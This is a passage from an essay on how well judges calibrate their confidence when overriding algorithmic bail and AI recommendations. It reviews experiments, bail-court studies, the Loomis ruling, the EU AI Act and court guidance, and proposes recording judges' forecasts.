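| Overrides only when she feels sure | 14 | 14 | 28 |

The tool is right more often than she is, but she does best by overriding it when she feels sure. More generally, say that she is right in R of the disagreements and overrides the tool S times, correctly in s of them. Her errors are her wrong overrides plus the cases where she gave up a correct answer:

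errors = (S − s) + (R − s) = S + R − 2s

Compared with always following the tool, a judge's overrides reduce errors only if more than half of them are right.

Poor resolution would make her overrides harmful. If she were right no more often when she felt sure than when she didn't, she would be right in 16 of the 40 sure cases and make 48 errors in total, eight more than if she always followed the tool. Overconfidence can do as much harm. If she felt sure in 40 more cases and were right in only 10 of them, she would override the tool 80 times, be right in 36 of those cases, and again make 48 errors in total.

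In the example, all errors are equally bad. A judge who thinks it worse to jail a harmless person than to release a dangerous one should need more confidence to override a recommendation to release than a recommendation to detain.

### Who gains from an algorithm's help

In *The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI*, Caplin, Deming and colleagues (2024) tested whether people with better-calibrated confidence gain more from AI. They showed 732 US adults 160 photographs of faces and asked for the probability that each person was over 21. They also showed 493 randomly chosen participants an AI's estimate for half of the photographs. The AI was more accurate than about 94 percent of people working alone.

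Access to the AI raised average accuracy by 6.9 percentage points, from 65.5 percent. Still, 68 percent of the people who had it did worse than they would have by copying all its answers. Overconfidence may be one reason. Among people working alone, 79.5 percent were overconfident, and average confidence was 10.6 percentage points higher than accuracy.

Among equally accurate people, those whose calibration was one standard deviation better gained about 1.4 points more from the AI. The estimates imply that people with low accuracy but good calibration would gain nearly 10 points, and accurate people with poor calibration less than three. More confident people lost out mainly where the AI was right, presumably because they rejected good advice, while less confident people lost out where it was wrong.

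The experiment doesn't show that improving a person's calibration would increase her gain from AI, because the researchers assigned the AI at random but couldn't do the same with calibration. People with good calibration may have gained more for another reason, such as paying closer attention, although the result hardly changed when the researchers controlled for scores on a reasoning test.

Martin's reanalysis of data on 227 radiologists found a similar pattern among professionals. AI help raised their average accuracy only from 90.1 to 90.6 percent. Among radiologists with similar accuracy, those whose calibration was one standard deviation better gained about half a percentage point more (p = 0.026). But when Martin measured calibration with expected calibration error instead of the gap between average confidence and average accuracy, the association was weaker and could easily have been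 due to chance (p = 0.24).

### Bail judges who beat the algorithm

Some judges improve on an algorithm's recommendations. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. The judges overrode 12 percent of the algorithm's recommendations to release and 54 percent of its recommendations to detain.

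A lenient judge will see more missed hearings and new arrests simply because she releases more people, so the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at her own release rate. If she released 80 percent of defendants, they estimated what would have happened had the court released the 80 percent with the lowest scores from the algorithm. Because the court assigned judges to cases almost at random, the researchers could use similar defendants whom more lenient judges had released to estimate how jailed defendants would have behaved if released.

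About 90 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm. The other 10 percent did better, though that share has a standard error of about six points. Nearly 70 percent of the judges would have done at least as well by choosing their overrides at random. On average, the judges' overrides raised the rate of missed hearings and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points. Still, skill seems to differ between judges, because those who did well in the first half of their cases tended to do well in the second.

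The stronger judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the weaker ones, and years of experience didn't predict which group a judge belonged to. The two groups seem to differ in how they used facts that the algorithm lacked. Weaker judges were less likely to release people with an out-of-state address or no telephone number, though neither fact predicted misconduct well. They were more likely to release people whose files noted an aggravating factor, such as a threat to others, which did predict misconduct. They also cut their release rate by 5.6 percentage points after hearing the case of an unrelated defendant who had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, whereas the stronger judges did not react this way.

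Angelova and colleagues surveyed 28 of the judges about the factors they weighed when setting cash bail, but the questions the paper describes don't cover confidence. Weaker judges override the algorithm about as often as stronger judges do, which suggests that many of them don't know their overrides are poor. If they knew, we would expect them to override less often.

Recommendations also affect how much a judge risks by making a decision, so lack of self-knowledge isn't the only possible explanation. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright compared bail cases with and without an explicit recommendation. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent in marginal cases, which is consistent with their making leniency less risky for the judge. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that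 judges seeking re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain just before the vote, then returned to normal. Judges learn nothing new about a defendant from an election. Better calibration might prevent overrides caused by misplaced confidence, but not decisions caused by fear of blame.

### Telling judges what happened

Judges seldom learn what happened to the people they released. Angelova and colleagues suggest, but did not test, giving judges regular feedback on released defendants who missed court or were arrested again, to help them learn which facts matter. Judges would also need to see those who did neither, because a report that covers only failures could mislead them. If 30 percent of the people who missed court had an out-of-state address, a judge might start detaining visitors from other states. But if 30 percent of those who returned also had one, the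 address doesn't help predict who will miss court.

Judges also learn little from the result of a single case. If a judge gives a defendant a 20 percent chance of missing court, neither his return nor his absence proves her wrong. A summary of many cases is more useful. If she gives each of 50 released defendants that same chance, about 10 should miss court. If 18 do, she has probably been too optimistic, because 18 or more would miss court less than 1 percent of the time if her forecasts were right.

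Feedback has had mixed results in experiments. It made lay people's forecasts of reoffending more accurate in Lin and colleagues' study, but more extreme and no more accurate in Green and Chen's. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* cites studies from 1994 and 2025 as evidence that learning the outcome after each judgment doesn't improve calibration. Caplin and colleagues are more hopeful, and cite a 2022 study by Haddara and Rahnev as an example of training that worked. According to its title, that study found a "reduction in bias but no change in sensitivity", so the benefit was limited.

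Feedback can't show a judge how the people she detains would have behaved if released. If she detains more people after each failure among those she releases, she will see fewer failures and may conclude that her judgment has improved.

### Deciding before seeing the score

A score that matches a judge's view supports that view only if she formed it before seeing the score. Deciding first also lets her record her confidence before and after she sees the score, so she or a researcher can measure how much the score changed it.

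Many courts would have to change their paperwork for judges to make a provisional decision before seeing the algorithm's advice. In the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, the judge receives the charges, the criminal record, the scores and the recommendation in a single report. Judges there generally decide from the report before the hearing, which usually lasts less than five minutes. A clerk could hold back the scores and the recommendation until the judge had entered a provisional decision, but this would take time that busy courts may not have.

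The evidence for having people judge a case before they see the algorithm's advice is weak. In Green and Chen's second experiment, people who made their own forecast before seeing the tool's did better than the other groups, but still worse than the tool by itself. In Agudo and colleagues' experiments, judging a case first did not protect people's final decisions from the AI's mistakes. Both sets of participants were lay people.

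Deciding first could also make a judge reluctant to change her mind. In an experiment by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, participants switched their answers in only 23 percent of disagreements with the tool, although switching would usually have been wise. But they all answered before seeing the tool's prediction, so we can't tell whether committing to an answer made them reluctant to switch.

### Showing how certain the tool is

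Showing an algorithm's confidence as a percentage beside each recommendation could help a judge see when it is likely to be wrong. Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, tested such percentages with 184 people who solved logic puzzles with an AI's help. Well-calibrated percentages improved accuracy by 20 percent, while miscalibrated ones improved it by only 2 percent. People tended to accept wrong recommendations when the AI's stated confidence was high, and they often rejected correct recommendations when miscalibrated percentages were low. They also considered the AI more useful when its confidence was high, so a developer who wants satisfied customers has a reason to make a tool display high confidence.

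Showing people an AI's probabilities isn't always better than showing them only its answer. When Cohen and colleagues gave people law school admission questions, those who saw the AI's probability for each option got 47.0 percent right, compared with 48.5 percent for those who saw only its answer. On visual puzzles, people who saw probabilities were the most accurate group, at 60.5 percent, but they did not differ significantly from the other groups with AI help.

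Even a perfectly calibrated percentage can be hard to combine with one's own judgment. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025) studied this with a card game and 703 participants in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*. In each round, the computer picked a card at random from a pile of 65 red and black cards. The player saw 21 cards from the pile, guessed the color of the picked card and said how confident they were. The player then saw the AI's probability that the card was red and could revise the guess.

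For example, the AI might estimate that two piles of cards are each 70 percent red when one is 80 percent red and the other 60 percent. Its estimate is then right on average. One group of players saw a display of cards skewed to make the 60 percent pile look redder than it was and the 80 percent pile look less red. These players tended to be more confident of red for the pile where red was less likely. The AI's estimate couldn't correct them because it was the same for both piles.

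In the other groups, the players' confidence fitted better with the AI's. When players in those groups started with the worse guess, they ended with the better one at least 15 percentage points more often than players in the skewed group did. Adjusting the AI's percentages to fit the skewed group's confidence improved decisions by only about two points.

Some bail judges may resemble the players who saw skewed cards. A judge who becomes more confident that a man will flee because he lives in another state is relying on a misleading clue, and she can't learn this from the tool's percentage. A developer could in theory adjust the percentages to suit such judges, but would first need many records of how confident they were and what happened afterwards.

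Courts would also need tools whose percentages are accurate. Few studies have checked this for risk scores, and the chatbots that John and colleagues tested often rated wrong answers as nearly certain.

### Adjusting people's confidence

Instead of changing what a tool displays, designers could try to change how sure its users feel. Takayanagi, Hashimoto and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact and Feasibility of Self-Confidence Shaping for AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, asked 121 online workers in the UK to read summaries of companies' earnings calls and predict whether the share price would rise or fall. Participants then saw an AI's prediction and could change their answer. These are the shares of disagreements in which they switched to the AI's answer:

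| | AI was right | AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Participant's confidence was high | 28% | 21% |
| Participant's confidence was low | 41% | 43% |

Takayanagi and colleagues conclude that adjusting confidence could improve performance by nearly 50 percent. Lowering confidence when the AI is right would raise acceptance of good advice from 28 to 41 percent (a relative increase of 48 percent), and raising it when the AI is wrong would cut acceptance of bad advice from 43 to 21 percent (a relative fall of 52 percent).

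These figures describe how often people take advice, not how often they are right. The researchers compared answers that people gave with high or low confidence, without changing anyone's confidence, and people may have been less confident about harder questions. The calculation also assumes that the designer knows when the AI is wrong, in which case the designer could correct the AI instead.

Lowering everyone's confidence could make decisions worse. Taken at face value, the figures imply 13 more switches to the AI's advice per 100 disagreements in which the AI was right, but 22 more per 100 in which it was wrong. The change would therefore improve decisions overall only if the AI were right in more than about 63 percent of disagreements.

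Takayanagi and colleagues found that people were more confident after reading summaries with positive or negative wording than after neutral ones, and suggest rewording texts to adjust readers' confidence. This method would be hard to defend in court, because a judge needs to read the evidence as the parties presented it. Software that softened a witness statement to make the judge less confident could also change the judge's view of the facts.

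### Training

Practice may be a better way to reduce overconfidence, because it can take place away from real cases. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration*, 300 novices judged images of blood cells. They practiced on 100 images with correct answers, then on another 100 with an AI's answers, and then took a test with no help. The AI was right about 94 percent of the time. One group saw its original percentages, which were too cautious given its accuracy. Another saw recalibrated percentages, which were usually close to 0 or 100, and a third saw only its yes-or-no answers.

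Only the group that saw the cautious percentages became better calibrated. The part of their Brier score that measures miscalibration fell from about 0.063 to 0.041, while it hardly changed in the other groups. The novices had started out overconfident. Unlike an AI whose high confidence was justified, the cautious AI gave them an example of the doubt that suited their own ability.

All three groups became slightly more accurate, by similar amounts. Participants who had seen the cautious percentages learned to be less sure in general, but not which images they should be less sure about. Similar training could correct a judge's average confidence without helping her identify the cases where she should override a tool. It could also harm people who are already underconfident, as the law students who reviewed debt cases may have been.

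The test came after the practice in the same session, so the benefit may not last. The paper also warns against secretly misreporting an AI's certainty. A court could avoid this by using cautious percentages only in exercises on closed cases, telling judges why, and showing accurate percentages in real cases.

In more traditional training, people make repeated forecasts and then see how their confidence compared with their results. Caplin and colleagues cite several studies in which training improved calibration, sometimes in less than an hour. For legal research, John and colleagues propose an "adversarial" style of teaching to prevent negligent use of AI, but they haven't tested it.

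None of the experiments on these remedies recruited judges or practicing lawyers. Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues tested a different remedy, asking lawyers to list reasons for failure, but it did not change their average confidence. The JudgeGPT lectures reached far more legal professionals, but the researchers didn't measure participants' confidence in their decisions.

### Warnings, oversight and court guidance

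Courts and legislators have mostly tried to stop judges from trusting algorithms too much. In *Loomis*, Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to eluding an officer, and the judge who sentenced him to six years had looked at his COMPAS score. The Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed this, but it required reports that contain a COMPAS score to warn judges that:

- the formula is a trade secret, so nobody can see how the tool weighs each fact;
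- the scores describe groups and can't identify the particular person who will reoffend;
- the tool compares defendants with a national sample, and no study had confirmed its accuracy in Wisconsin;
- some studies question whether it unfairly classifies minority offenders as high-risk;
- its developers designed it for decisions by the corrections department, not for sentencing.

The warning about groups could improve a judge's forecasts if it stops her from assuming that everyone in a high-risk group will probably reoffend. But the list doesn't show how often the scores are right or which ones to doubt. If a general warning led the judge who disagreed with the tool in 100 cases to override it every time, her errors would rise from 28 to 60.

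*Loomis* also requires judges to give reasons besides the algorithm's score that independently support the sentence. This protects defendants from being sentenced on a score alone. It might also make judges more confident without improving their sentences, since giving reasons can raise confidence.

The European Union's AI Act (2024) applies to a wider range of tools. It classes AI as high-risk if courts use it to help research or interpret facts and law, or to apply the law to a case. Developers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly and override it. Developers must also state each system's accuracy in its instructions. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest.

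Telling judges how accurate a tool is could help them decide when to rely on it. Warning them about automation bias may help less, at least with risk scores, because Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found no sign that judges rely on these too much. The warning could also lead judges to override the scores more often, and Angelova and colleagues' results suggest that many overrides are mistakes. It makes more sense for assistants that draft text, because they can invent citations.

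Recent court guidance emphasizes checking, which can improve resolution. Guidance for judges in England and Wales, updated in October 2025, tells them to verify AI output and holds them personally responsible for anything produced in their name. The US federal judiciary's interim guidance of July 2025 also calls for verification and cautions against delegating decisions to AI.

None of these measures records judges' confidence or compares it with results. A court could do both by adding one private question to its bail form: "How likely is this defendant to miss a hearing if released?" The judge would answer before and after seeing the score, and court staff could later check the answers against whether released defendants missed a hearing.

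### Objections to measuring judges' confidence

Judges might object that they have to rule firmly even when they are unsure. A losing party is more likely to accept an order that says the court "is satisfied" than one that says the judge was 60 percent sure. Lawyers would also quote the percentage on appeal.

A judge can issue a firm order without being certain. In most civil cases, a claim succeeds if it is more likely true than not, so a judge who thinks the claim is 55 percent likely to be true can properly rule for the claimant without hedging. She can leave her confidence level out of the judgment, and the court can limit published calibration results to large groups of judges and cases.

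The objection is stronger for criminal verdicts. A judge who convicts a defendant but privately records an 80 percent chance of guilt has arguably recorded a reasonable doubt. The defendant's lawyers would have a good argument for seeing that figure, and judges who expected this might write 99 percent every time. It would be safer to start by recording confidence in bail forecasts, because the law already accepts that they are uncertain and courts can check them against what happens later.

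Iris van Domselaar and Isabella Banks argue in *Loss of Judicial Sight?* (2026, abstract on Legal Theory Blog) that a decision aid may also change what a judge notices. They write that guidelines for judges have paid considerable attention to how AI might limit judges' discretion, but that its effect on "judicial perception", a judge's capacity to notice the important facts of a case and give them their proper value, has been largely overlooked. From three hypothetical cases, each with a different AI tool, they conclude that such tools are more likely to draw attention away from the details of a case, or to entrench a judge's existing biases, than to help her see clearly.

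Good calibration could hide the harm done when a judge relies on a risk report and overlooks other information. For example, among 100 released defendants, half might have a 90 percent chance of returning to court and half a 50 percent chance because they have no way to travel there. A judge who notices this forecasts 90 percent for the first group and 50 percent for the second. Another judge reads only the report's summary, misses both the transport problem and the chance to arrange a ride, and forecasts 70 percent for everyone. Both judges are perfectly calibrated, but the first has an expected Brier score of 0.17 and the second 0.21, where lower is better.

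A court can detect this kind of loss by measuring resolution as well as calibration. It can't measure everything van Domselaar and Banks care about, such as whether a judge recognizes what a sentence will mean to the offender's children, because no later event shows whether she gave that fact proper weight.

Their argument rests on imagined cases, and the evidence from real judges is more mixed. The stronger bail judges in Angelova and colleagues' study used facts outside the algorithm well, even though the score was on the same report. The weaker judges also noticed extra facts but gave too much weight to details such as an out-of-state address. Drawing their attention away from those details might improve their decisions. Researchers could test how a tool affects judges' attention by giving judges the same file with and without a score and asking them afterwards which facts they remember.
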